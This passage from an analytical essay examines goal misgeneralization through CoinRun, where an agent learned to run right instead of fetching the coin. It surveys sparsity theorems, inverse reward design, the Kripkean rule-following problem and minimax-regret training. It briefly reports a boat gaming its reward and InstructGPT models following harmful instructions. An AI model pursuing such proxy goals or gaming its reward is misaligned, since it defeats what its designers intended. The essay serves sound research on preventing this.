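This condition concerns the features in A jointly, so each combination of them must be as frequent in the test as in training. All other features may change in any way. The guarantee holds because whether h and f disagree about an example depends only on the features in A. If these keep their joint distribution, disagreements are as rare in the test as in training. For example, if the learned rule does not use the red pixel, the pixel can turn yellow without affecting the guarantee.

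The theorem is about classifiers, but one can apply it to CoinRun by treating each moment of play as an example with two yes-or-no features, "touching the coin" and "at the end", and asking whether the moment brings reward. The rules "reward comes with the coin" and "reward comes with the end" each use one feature, so sparsity favours neither. If one is the true rule and the other is the learned rule, A contains both features. In training, the two features always had the same value. Once the coin moves, the agent can touch the coin without being at the end, or be at the end without touching it. The joint distribution of the features has changed, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

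Keeping each feature as common in the test as in training would not help. Suppose the coin and the end are both present in half of the training examples and both absent in the other half. In the test, half of the examples have the coin without the end, and half have the end without the coin. Each feature is still present half of the time, but a learner that chose the wrong rule is wrong about every test example.

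A second version of the theorem allows the two distributions to differ somewhat, using a number r, between 0 and 1, that measures how much rarer an event can be in training than in the test. The number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/r. If the coin and the end never separate in training, r is 0 and no number of examples is enough. If 2% of the training examples come from the test distribution, r is at least 0.02, and about fifty times as many examples, or somewhat more, are enough. But this assumes a learner that fits every training example exactly. Real training tolerates a few errors, which is one reason why agents in two of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes still pursued the proxy when several per cent of the levels distinguished it from the goal.

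Sparsity also requires a list of features, so Goodman's objection applies again. If the list contained "grue or bleen" in place of "green or blue", the grue rule would be the sparse one. Aaronson and colleagues accept that their account assumes a world already divided into features, such as sights and sounds. They also prove a version for rules that depend on a few linear combinations of the features, so that rotating the coordinates makes no difference, but this version does not cover Goodman's redefinition of the colours, which is not a rotation. The list is not obvious for the CoinRun agent either, because its input is 12,288 colour values, none of which is "coin" or "end".

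One could instead measure simplicity by what a network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect this to favour proxy goals in many cases, because a proxy may use simpler features than the intended goal or may bring reward more often. They thought "move right" was probably easier to learn than "go to the coin". If so, the CoinRun agent learned to move right because that goal was simpler by this measure, even though the designers intended it to go to the coin.

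### How the learner breaks the tie

Two parts of a single agent can even learn different goals from the same levels and rewards. Langosco and colleagues' training algorithm trained an *actor*, which chooses the moves, together with a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the character pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back. Instead, in all 114 cases in which the actor reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. The critic had come to value being at the wall, while the actor had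 learned to move right.

Position in CoinRun might be a special kind of cue, since running right takes so little perception. Langosco and colleagues removed this difference in a maze game where the agent could follow either colour or shape. During training, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line, which appeared in random places. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, also in random places. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The researchers describe this as goal misgeneralization only on a condition: "If it is meant to collect lines and not gems". The training levels fit that condition and its opposite equally well, because the line in them was always yellow.

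*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) tested whether these networks prefer colour to shape, using more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million test episodes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found a flaw in the original set-up. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made the line vanish about half of the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. Some of the preference for the gem could therefore have arisen because it was visible more often. They built a simpler maze in which both objects had pure colours and stayed visible. Then they trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting numbers and the training levels it receives.

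Most of these agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line, although several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line, while others still went for the yellow gem. All of them had learned from the same kind of levels with the same procedure, and most found their way through the maze as well as before.

The explanation seems to lie in how computers store colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a high value in both red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by its red values, its green values or both. To an agent that relies on red, the yellow gem stands out and a green line hardly does. To an agent that relies on green, both objects stand out, and the line has the familiar shape. One agent's apparent preference for colour and another's for shape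 may have begun with an arbitrary choice between red and green values.

To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice predicted fairly well whether it would prefer the yellow gem to a red line, explaining 56% of the variation between agents, but the researchers had expected a closer relationship. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape. The researchers also trained 512 agents to find a white line, and a few behaved in ways that no other agent did. Only one, for example, was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

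These results also complicate the appeal to sparsity, because the experimenters described the task in terms of colour and shape, but a colour channel, which was not part of that description, seems to have decided most cases. The outcome is not always this variable. The CoinRun agents consistently ran past the coin across random seeds. A learner's biases can be strong enough to give the same result every time or weak enough for chance to decide, and we cannot tell which to expect from the training levels alone.

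No general theory yet predicts the outcome, even for very small networks. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, includes a one-dimensional version of CoinRun. A two-layer network learns to imitate perfect play, with the coin in a random place in a fraction ε of the training episodes. The problem is to find the probability, over random starting points, that the trained network will move right when the coin is on the left. The answer should depend on ε, the size of the network, and how the input represents the coin and the level.

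For linear rules, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, it is already known that the way the inputs are written determines which one the trained rule follows, whatever the starting weights. Suppose two inputs always point the same way in training, but one is on a scale three times as large. Each training step then changes the larger input's weight three times as much. As training continues, the weights keep growing and any initial difference between them becomes negligible. If the two inputs later conflict, the larger one contributes nine times as much to the result, three times for its size and three times for its weight, so the rule follows it. If the coin's position happened to be written on the larger scale, the agent would go to the coin.

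In September 2026, Levine listed the problem as open for two-layer networks of finite size, even with only two hidden units and the coin always at the end. A solution would tell designers which rule to expect from a given network. In stating the problem, Levine already treats "go to the coin" as the intended goal and "move right" as the proxy, a choice made by the people who built the game.

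## Judging by what the designer intended

The agent in CoinRun ran past the coin to a wall. One way to judge this behavior is to define the task as whatever its designers set out to have done. They wanted coins collected, and they cared about reaching the end of the level only as a way of getting to the coin. By this standard, the end is incidental, and an agent that goes there for its own sake has the wrong goal.

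On this view, the question has a definite answer even though the training levels don't settle it, and that answer would stand even if nobody ever moved the coin. The view also gives a sensible result for the imaginary designer who added a coin only to check that the agent had crossed the level. For that designer, reaching the end is the task and the coin is incidental, although the program is the same. The premise about what a task is comes close to a definition, while the premise about CoinRun is a historical claim about a few researchers at OpenAI, whose papers contain some evidence on it.

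### What the designers wrote

The first CoinRun paper gave the goal as collecting the coin "that lies at the end of the level". A year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) included CoinRun in the set of 16 games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, and gave the goal as to "collect the coin at the far right of the level". Both sentences name the coin as the thing to collect and use the position to describe where it is. Someone who asks for the milk in the fridge usually still wants it if it turns out to be on the table. The wording is therefore slight evidence that the intended goal was the coin rather than its position, but only slight, because people also use such phrases when the place matters.

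The other games in the set are better evidence. In Leaper, the player is rewarded for crossing a road and a river to a finish line. In FruitBot, a robot gets a small reward for each piece of fruit and a large one for reaching the end of the level. So the designers could reward an agent for reaching a place when they wanted to, but in CoinRun they rewarded only the coin. In Ninja, however, the reward comes from a mushroom at the end of the level, and play stops there. An object in that position could easily be a visible finish line.

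The designers also intended the whole set to measure how well agents cope with new levels. They wanted performance to depend mainly on recognising important objects and responding with the right movements. To find the trivially achievable score, they trained a policy whose view of the game was blanked out. In CoinRun it scored 5 out of 10, so it got the coin in about half of the levels. They wanted agents to do better than this by seeing obstacles and getting past them, which an agent that runs to the end does very well.

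Neither paper describes ordinary CoinRun levels with the coin anywhere else. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin for their own purposes and took collecting it to be the intended goal. The original designers would probably have agreed. But "the designer's intent" now covers two groups, and only Langosco and colleagues are on record as having considered the levels in which the agent went wrong.

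### When the reward is wrong already

People who judge by intent need to distinguish CoinRun from the more familiar problem of *misspecification*, in which the reward function rewards something other than what the designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a racing game in which a boat went round in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Anyone watching the training could have seen that the boat was earning a high reward without racing. In CoinRun, training showed no such mismatch, because every rewarded episode was also one the designers would have been pleased with.

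*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accordingly treats CoinRun as a case of a correctly specified goal, because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. The program does work that way, but in the training levels the agent also received a reward if and only if it reached the end. To call the reward correct, one has to compare what the program would reward outside those levels with what the designer wanted.

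Whether the reward function and the result are good depends on what the designer wanted. The designer who wanted an agent to cross the level has a misspecified reward function, since it would reward stopping at a coin halfway along. But the fault doesn't show in any training level, and the agent that runs to the end has learned exactly what she wanted. For the designer who wanted coins, the same reward function is correct, but the same agent has learned the wrong thing.

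### Treating the reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat working out the designer's intent as a calculation. In their main example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target and writes a reward function that suits the grass and dirt she expects it to meet. The robot later comes across lava, which Alice never thought about, so her reward function gives no sensible value for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and take into account the surroundings she had in mind when she wrote it.

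The inference needs a model of how designers choose rewards. Let M be the training world, w* the reward Alice really wants the robot to earn, and w the reward she writes down. Each is a list of weights on features, such as the number of steps on grass. For a run ξ, let φ(ξ) be the total of each feature during the run. The probability that she writes w is then

P(w | w*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)]),

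where the expectation covers the runs that a robot pursuing w would make in M. In words, Alice tends to write rewards that lead to behaviour she likes in the training world. The number β measures how good she is at this: at zero she writes rewards at random, and at high values she almost never makes a mistake. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round and gives the probability of each possible w*:

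P(w* | w, M) ∝ P(w | w*, M) · P(w*).

In the five-cell game, an agent starts in cell 3 and makes four moves, and the coin lies in cell 5. Suppose the designer wants either the coin, a visit to cell 5 or a visit to cell 1. She can write a reward of 1 for any of them, β is 3, and she writes the reward for the coin. If she wants the coin, a reward for the coin and a reward for cell 5 both produce the right behaviour, so each has a weight of e³, about 20.1, while a reward for cell 1 has a weight of 1. The probability that she writes the coin reward is therefore 20.1 / 41.2, or 0.49. If she wants cell 5, the weights are the same, so the probability is again 0.49. If she wants cell 1, the reward for cell 1 has a weight of 20.1 and the other two have a weight of 1 each, so the probability that she writes the coin reward by mistake is 1 / 22.1, or 0.045.

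These figures give the middle column of the table if we start with no reason to expect one wish over another. The right-hand column shows the result if she also writes a separate reward for a level with the coin in cell 1 and again chooses the coin.

| What the designer wants | After one reward (coin in cell 5) | After a second reward (coin in cell 1) |
|---|---|---|
| the coin | 48% | 84% |
| cell 5 | 48% | 8% |
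| cell 1 | 4% | 8% |

On this account, a reward for the coin is no better evidence that the designer wants the coin than that she wants cell 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this. If two rewards would produce similar behaviour in training, they want the robot to treat them as equally likely, "regardless of which one the designer actually specified". In CoinRun, their method would remove the most obvious argument for the coin, that the designers wrote "coin" in the program.

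This seems to ignore some evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret speech: a listener who hears that some of the apples are red infers that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all". Similarly, a designer who wanted the agent in cell 5 would probably have rewarded it for reaching cell 5, since that reward is no harder to write. The formula leaves this out because it assumes the designer cares only about how the robot behaves in training. If it also assumed that designers tend to write down what they want directly, the coin would gain some support as the intended goal. How much would depend on how often real designers do this, which the paper did not study.

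The second column corresponds to the approach in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), where designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and the method combines them as evidence of what the designers intended. In the example, adding one more level makes the coin clearly the most likely goal. But the designer has to think of that level, and if she had, she could also have put it in the training set.

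### The lava experiment

To test the method, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a simulated grid world with grass, dirt, targets and lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared a robot that took the written reward literally with one that inferred a range of possible rewards, and counted how often each entered lava.

To act on its uncertainty, the second robot drew a sample of possible rewards from the inferred distribution. It valued each step by the least favourable reward in the sample and chose the route that did best. Since every weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour in a world without lava, the sample included rewards that heavily penalised lava, and the robot therefore went round it.

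One version of the experiment closely resembles CoinRun. The robot had two sensors, and in training both identified every type of terrain correctly. In the test, one sensor identified lava as a target and the other identified it as grass. A robot that took the reward literally could go to the lava if the reward happened to rely on the wrong sensor. The cautious robot could not tell which sensor the designer cared about, so it went to a target on which both agreed. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle has no comparable option, because the coin and the end of the level are in different places.

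In both of these versions, the robot that made the inference entered lava less often than the literal one. It also did so when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues removed the labels and gave it 50 raw measurements for each cell, with a reward fitted to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted each cell into grass, dirt or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes classified lava as a target. The robot that made the inference did worse because the possible rewards were harder to infer from terrain that the classifier had already sorted.

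These results are encouraging about the planning, but they provide little evidence about intent. Alice was simulated, and the researchers decided what she wanted. The robot also never learned that she disliked lava. It avoided lava because lava's value was unknown, and as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, it would have avoided an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason. They expected that robots would eventually have to ask the designer about such cases.

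### Designers who have not decided, or do not agree

Asking what the designer intended helps only if the designer had a preference. In the maze experiment with the yellow line, Langosco and colleagues' verdict depended on whether they meant the agent to collect lines, but nobody needed lines or yellow things. If the researchers had no preference, their intent can't be used to judge the agents that chose the gem.

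In larger projects, several intentions may conflict. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a set of language models that OpenAI trained to answer users' requests. About 40 contractors, called labellers, ranked alternative answers to the same request. A separate network learned to predict their rankings, and its predictions served as the reward.

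The stated aim was a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. These goals can conflict, for instance when a user asks for something dangerous. For the training data, Ouyang and colleagues told the labellers to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which they describe as "what we really care about". The instructions differed for practical reasons, because it is hard to decide which requests a model should refuse, and a model trained to refuse some might also refuse innocent ones. The resulting models followed most instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

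Suppose such a model gives a detailed answer to a dangerous question. If the intended goal is what the researchers really cared about, the reward already conflicted with that goal in training, so this is misspecification. If the intended goal is what they told the labellers to reward, the model did as they intended. It could also be misgeneralization, if the labellers would have ranked a polite refusal above the detailed answer but never had one to rank. Choosing between these descriptions requires deciding whose intention counts and at what stage of the project.

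Labellers and customers were involved as well as the researchers. Labellers who produced training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and for most comparisons the researchers collected only one labeller's opinion. Customers supplied many of the requests, and Ouyang and colleagues note that a customer may want users to spend as long as possible on a platform, which the users may not want. A person with a clear intention can also be mistaken about what is worth wanting. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes intentions from desires and values partly for this reason, and argues that there may be reasons to limit the role of intentions no matter how well a system follows them.

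CoinRun's designers also chose to put every coin at the end of the level. In the 2019 set of games, the program usually places objects at random among the valid positions, with exceptions for some games. The published list of what varies in CoinRun includes the platform sections, crates and obstacles, but not the coin. If everything the designers chose is part of the task, then so is the coin's position.

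But designers can want the coin to be at the end without wanting the agent to go to the end. They may have put it there for convenience, or to make the agent pass all the obstacles. They may also have meant the position as a hint, since a player who knows that the coin is always on the right knows which way to run. In that case they would have been happy for an agent to use the end as a cue, but that would not mean they wanted it as a goal. The papers do not explain the choice.

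### Intentions about levels nobody considered

Even a designer with a clear intention has thought about only a limited number of levels. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke published an argument, based on his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, that makes this a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives an example. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done so far fits both meanings, but if they meant quus, the right answer is 5.

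The sceptic grants that the person remembers everything and fully knows their own mind, then asks what fact about them makes it true that they meant plus. Recalling an instruction, such as "count the two piles together", does not help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the argument to language models, with the training data in place of the person's past sums.

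The sceptic's argument applies equally to the designer. She remembers wanting the agent to "get the coin", but the sceptic suggests that she meant "get the coin if it is at the end, and otherwise run to the end". Every level she built and looked at fits both interpretations. If her intention was only ever about those levels, appealing to it cannot settle what they left open. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) draws the related conclusion that any goal given to a machine has an unspecifiable number of interpretations, and that the machine may settle on one that is not incorrect but that people do not approve of.

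At full strength, the argument would mean that nobody has ever meant anything by a word, a conclusion Kripke himself called "insane and intolerable". It would be no more of a problem for intent than for any other standard for judging the agent, because they all have to be put into words. The milder worry, that a designer may never have decided what she wants in a new kind of level, is more serious for CoinRun.

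The most practical reply is to show her the level and ask. On this view, her intention includes what she was already disposed to say about cases she hadn't yet seen, and she would almost certainly say that the agent should take the coin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* lists the usual objections to explaining meaning by dispositions. People's dispositions are finite, but rules such as addition cover infinitely many cases. People are also disposed to make mistakes. And dispositions determine only what someone would say, not what they ought to say given what they meant.

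The finiteness of dispositions hardly matters in CoinRun, since anyone can look at a level and give an answer. Mistakes matter more, because the designer's answer might depend on whether she is asked if the agent should run past a coin or if it should give up halfway through a level. The last objection matters most, because her answer might be a new decision. If she says "of course, I always meant the coin", she is reporting an intention that the agent failed to fulfil. But she might instead say "I never thought about that, but let's say the coin". That sets a goal for the next agent, and it is hard to see how the previous one had already missed it.

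Other philosophers reply that intentions cover unconsidered cases on their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who intends to see Sartre's *No Exit* on Wednesday at a particular theatre. Going to that performance fulfils the intention even if the person never thought about which seat they would have. An intention to have coins collected might cover coins in the middle of a level just as easily. Kripke rejected this kind of answer because it assumes the very fact the sceptic asked for.

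In Kripke's own solution, as Barman and colleagues summarise it, an answer is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction. This works well for the word "coin", since English speakers would correct anyone who said that a coin stopped being one when it moved. It works less well for the task, because running to the right-hand end is itself a custom of platform games. Barman and colleagues add that people continue to correct a speaker, whereas a model in a test is judged only against a fixed record of past judgments. Nobody corrected the CoinRun agent at all after training.

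For the moved coin, these replies mostly agree. The designers used an ordinary word in its ordinary sense and would very probably confirm that if asked, which is enough to say what they intended. The same kind of evidence would not be enough for the yellow gem and the red line, because the researchers might have no view about those cases.

### Why the coin looks like the goal

People are confident that the coin is the goal partly because of how it looks. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on appearance. They built a small platform game in which the player had to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They gave no instructions about the goal. They then redrew the game in several versions, without changing its rules or layout, and recruited 120 new players for each.

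| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks of various colours | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual clues about objects removed | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. In the version with plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Players could still see that there were objects, but no longer knew which to fetch first. In the version with misleading pictures, the monster and spikes looked like coins and ice cream, so touching what looked like a coin killed the player. The 20-minute average probably understates how hard this version was, because many players gave up before finishing.

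Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game with similar changes. Neither removing the meaning of the pictures nor hiding the objects among other blocks made a significant difference to the agent, which had no prior knowledge that keys open doors. Similarly, the yellow disc in CoinRun is just some yellow pixels to an untrained agent, although it looks like a prize to a person.

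Such expectations can also mislead people. In another game, 30 players controlled a robot and could see a princess. They went straight to her, which ended the game, and missed the rewards hidden elsewhere in the level. An agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much. Someone judging the random agent by the game's apparent goal would have said that it was wandering off instead of rescuing the princess.

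Dubey and colleagues mention that players also expect moving up and to the right to mean progress, so people's expectations do not all favour the coin. In the original CoinRun levels, a new player would never have to choose between following that expectation and going for the coin. The picture of the coin is still some evidence of intent, because the designers knew what coins mean to players and chose to draw one. But they were relying on knowledge that people share and that the agent did not have.

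### A standard the learner never receives

Suppose two designers run the original CoinRun training with the same random seed. One wants an agent that collects coins, and the other wants an agent that crosses levels. They end up with identical networks, and when the coin is moved, both agents run to the end of the level. Judged by what the designers intended, the first agent has failed and the second has succeeded, even though the agents are the same.

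The designer's intent can be a standard for judging the result of training. If a locksmith cuts two identical keys for two different locks, one of them may be a bad key because it doesn't open the lock the customer wanted it for. Similarly, the designer can judge a trained agent by whether it is what she wanted, and in CoinRun it is not.

People usually expect more than a departure from the designer's intent before they say a learner made a mistake. If a teacher gives a pupil ten examples that fit two rules, then marks the pupil wrong for using the rule she did not have in mind, the test is unfair. The pupil could at least have asked her, or guessed from what teachers usually want. The CoinRun agent received images and rewards, and had no way to represent that somebody might want something else.

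Alice's robot has more information: her reward function as a formula, a model of the world she wrote it for, and an assumption about how designers choose rewards. From these it can work out that it does not know what she thinks of lava. If it drove into the lava anyway, one could reasonably say that it had ignored evidence about her wishes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit the underlying assumption that the designer implicitly knows the true reward, even though she may have written down a different one. Telling a learner in words what its designer wants would be a more direct way to help it meet the standard, but the words could only convey a preference that the designer had actually formed.

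## Judging by the levels the agent will face later

A trained CoinRun agent can also be judged by how it does in the levels it meets after training, regardless of what the game's designers intended. By this standard, called generalizability, a feature is a spurious cue if relying on it works in the training levels but fails in the deployment levels. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on both distributions of levels. For example, running to the end of the level is a fault only if the coin is no longer there in deployment.

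### Definitions with two distributions

Some recent definitions mention both distributions explicitly. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) divides an input x into a core part xᶜ and a spurious part xˢ. Among examples with the same label y, the core part has the same distribution in training and in the test, but the spurious part does not:

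P_train(xᶜ | y) = P_test(xᶜ | y),  P_train(xˢ | y) ≠ P_test(xˢ | y).

We can apply this to CoinRun by treating each moment of play as an example, labeled by whether it brings reward. In the original levels, the character is both touching the coin and standing at the end of the level at every rewarded moment. In levels where the coin has been moved, the character is still touching the coin whenever it gets a reward, but is seldom at the end. So the coin is the core part and the end is the spurious part. If the test rewarded reaching the end instead, the same formula would make the end the core part and the coin the spurious part.

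*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines a spurious feature differently, as one that adds information about the target beyond what the core feature provides in training, but adds none in deployment. In the original CoinRun levels, touching the coin already determines whether there is a reward, so being at the end of the level adds no information. Oddly, the end is therefore not a spurious feature under this definition, however badly the agent does when the coin moves. The definition applies only to cues that add information in training, and two cues that always occur together add none to each other.

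The review *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) starts from the statistical definition and says that the non-causal link between a picture's background and its label leads to a relationship that differs between training and test. But a non-causal link can also stay the same, like the one between moonlight and the tides. In *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, Zuo and Wang (2026) studied when non-causal links help prediction and when they harm it.

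In their main example, an outcome Y has two causes, C₁ and C₂, but a forecaster can observe only C₂. A third quantity, X, has no effect on Y, but it depends on C₁ and so carries some information about the hidden cause. A laboratory measurement, for instance, can stand in for a state of the body that nobody observes directly. The model is

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise,  X = C₁ − C₂ + noise,

where the two causes and the two noise terms are independent and each has a variance of 1. The best forecast from C₂ alone has an average squared error of 2, and using X as well reduces this to 1.5. Suppose the measurement then gets worse, which adds further noise of variance v to X. The forecast that uses X now has an error of 1.5 + v/4. It is still the better forecast as long as v is below 2, and above that it is the worse one.

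X is non-causal throughout, so its correlation with Y is always spurious under the statistical definition. If we judge by deployment instead, a forecaster should use X while the measurement is good and drop it when the measurement is bad. Zuo and Wang conclude that no fixed choice of variables is best for every shift. Similarly, the end of a CoinRun level is an excellent guide to the coin's location until someone edits the level generator.

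### One policy for every level

It would be unfair to blame an agent for failing a test that no agent could pass. To exclude such tests from benchmarks, *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) proposes that there should be a single policy that is optimal in all the training, validation and test tasks.

In image classification, a picture has the same correct label wherever it appears, but in reinforcement learning the best action for the same observation can differ between tasks. Irpan and Song give the example of simulated robots whose gravity varies from task to task. The policy receives only the current positions and velocities of the joints, which do not reveal the gravity. Because the best movement is different in low and high gravity, no such policy can be best in both. The designers can fix the benchmark by adding the gravity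 to the observation, or by giving the policy a record of recent movements from which it can infer the gravity. CoinRun's varied background textures do not cause this problem, since they never change the best action.

In the five-cell game, the principle does not favour reaching the coin over reaching cell 5 as the goal. The agent starts in cell 3, and the coin is in cell 5 in training and cell 1 in the test. If both training and the test reward reaching the coin, going to the coin earns 0.9 in both and no policy does better, so the test satisfies the principle. If the test instead rewards reaching cell 5, wherever the coin is, always moving right earns 0.9 in both, so this test satisfies the principle equally well.

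The principle requires only that a suitable policy exists, not that an agent could learn it. It would exclude a test that rewarded reaching the coin in some levels and reaching cell 5 in others, with nothing to indicate which. But a designer could make that test acceptable by colouring the background blue when the coin is rewarded and green when cell 5 is. One policy would then be optimal in every level, even though nothing in training could have taught an agent what the colours meant.

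Irpan and Song point out that even when the principle holds, a policy can be the best possible in training without being the best over all the tasks. The agent that always moves right is an example. They also assume that the training and test tasks come from the same distribution, but Langosco and colleagues tested their agents on levels that the training generator could not produce. In CoinRun, the principle holds only roughly, because the image is centred on the character and a distant coin may be out of view.

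### The proxy-distinguishing shift

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the change from training to deployment more exactly, for cases in which someone has already said which goal is intended. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing, meaning that some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the intended goal by more than a margin C. In deployment this fraction rises to β. All other levels are non-distinguishing, and

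0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1.

The dangerous case is an α close to 0 with a β close to 1. In the CoinRun experiment α was exactly 0.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which looks for a high average reward on a fixed set of levels. Real training stops somewhat short of the best policy, so they suppose that it may return any policy within a small amount ε of the best. They also scale rewards so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, some policy π that training may return is the best possible for the proxy goal in deployment, and for the intended goal it satisfies

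max V(Λ_train) − V(π; Λ_train) ≤ ε,  max V(Λ_deploy) − V(π; Λ_deploy) > βC.

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment it loses more than C in a fraction β of the levels.

In the five-cell game, suppose the coin is in cell 1 in 1% of the training levels and half of the deployment levels. Always moving right then loses 0.009 on average in training and 0.45 in deployment. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best policy could therefore end with an agent that always moves right. The theorem does not give the probability of this, because it leaves out the learner's biases.

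The second theorem concerns a different aim, *minimax expected regret*. Here an adversary chooses, for each policy, the distribution of levels on which that policy has the most regret. Training looks for the policy whose worst case is least bad. With G for regret, the aim is

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ).

Any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best possible value in deployment, whatever the deployment distribution. If the agent can observe the whole level, this follows because a policy that acts as well as possible in every level has no regret anywhere, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every distribution, including the deployment distribution. Always moving right does not qualify, since the adversary can put the coin in cell 1 every time and produce a regret of 0.9.

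This theorem does not involve α, because the adversary can use any possible level, including ones the training generator never produces. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that a policy within ε of the best on every possible distribution must be within ε of the minimum.

The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot observe the whole level. Suppose the five-cell agent cannot see the coin, which may be in cell 1 or cell 5. Four moves are not enough to visit both. Choosing a direction at random minimizes the agent's worst-case average regret, which is then 0.45. If the coin is in cell 5 in every deployment level, always moving right would have given zero regret. The version of the theorem for such games allows for this gap of 0.45.

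### How well this worked in the mazes

No training program can search every possible level, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested approximations of the adversary in their three maze games. Each maze was a 13-by-13 grid where each free cell had a 25% chance of being a wall. In the game with keys and chests, a typical training level had 3 keys and 10 chests. A distinguishing level had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that focused on gathering keys wasted time. The agents trained for 400 million steps in this game and 200 million in the other two.

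The approximate methods replayed levels with high regret, with or without random edits. In the main experiments, the edits could make more distinguishing levels from existing ones but could not create the first one. Estimating regret requires a value for the maximum reward possible in a level. The researchers either calculated this maximum or used the highest reward the agent had obtained there.

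When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10% of its levels to be distinguishing ones, whereas all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The strongest combination, edited copies with the true maximum, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

With the estimated maximum, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels of that game, so an agent rarely does well there by luck. Its best result so far is therefore a poor estimate of the maximum, and a level in which it has always done badly appears to have little regret.

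Longer training is a simpler remedy, and it helped a little. In the game with the dish, one training level in 1,000 was distinguishing in one setting. After 200 million steps in that setting, ordinary training gradually stopped producing agents that went for the dish. With rarer distinguishing levels, even 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. This fits the first theorem, in which longer training corresponds to a smaller ε.

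The 1% threshold for that game depends on how the input represents the dish. The researchers had deliberately made it conspicuous by giving the network the dish's position six times and the cheese's position only once. When they gave each position once, ordinary training was fairly reliable even with few distinguishing levels.

Another adversary, which looked for levels with low reward instead of high regret, mostly found levels in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. In the game with the cheese in the corner, these made up around 80% of its collection for most training distributions, compared with about 18% of the levels from the ordinary generator. The agents trained with this adversary did badly everywhere. An adversary that looks for high regret does not favor such levels, because an agent that fails to get unreachable cheese has no regret.

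### When nobody can train on a distinguishing level

These results depend on two stated assumptions: that an agent can train in distinguishing levels once the method has found them, and that the reward in those levels favours the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that real reward functions may well be wrong in such unusual cases.

The assumption about reward matters because the guarantee applies to whichever goal is rewarded in the unusual levels. Suppose the adversary puts the coin in cell 1 and the program gives reward for reaching cell 5. Minimax training would then produce an agent that goes to cell 5, with the same guarantee as before.

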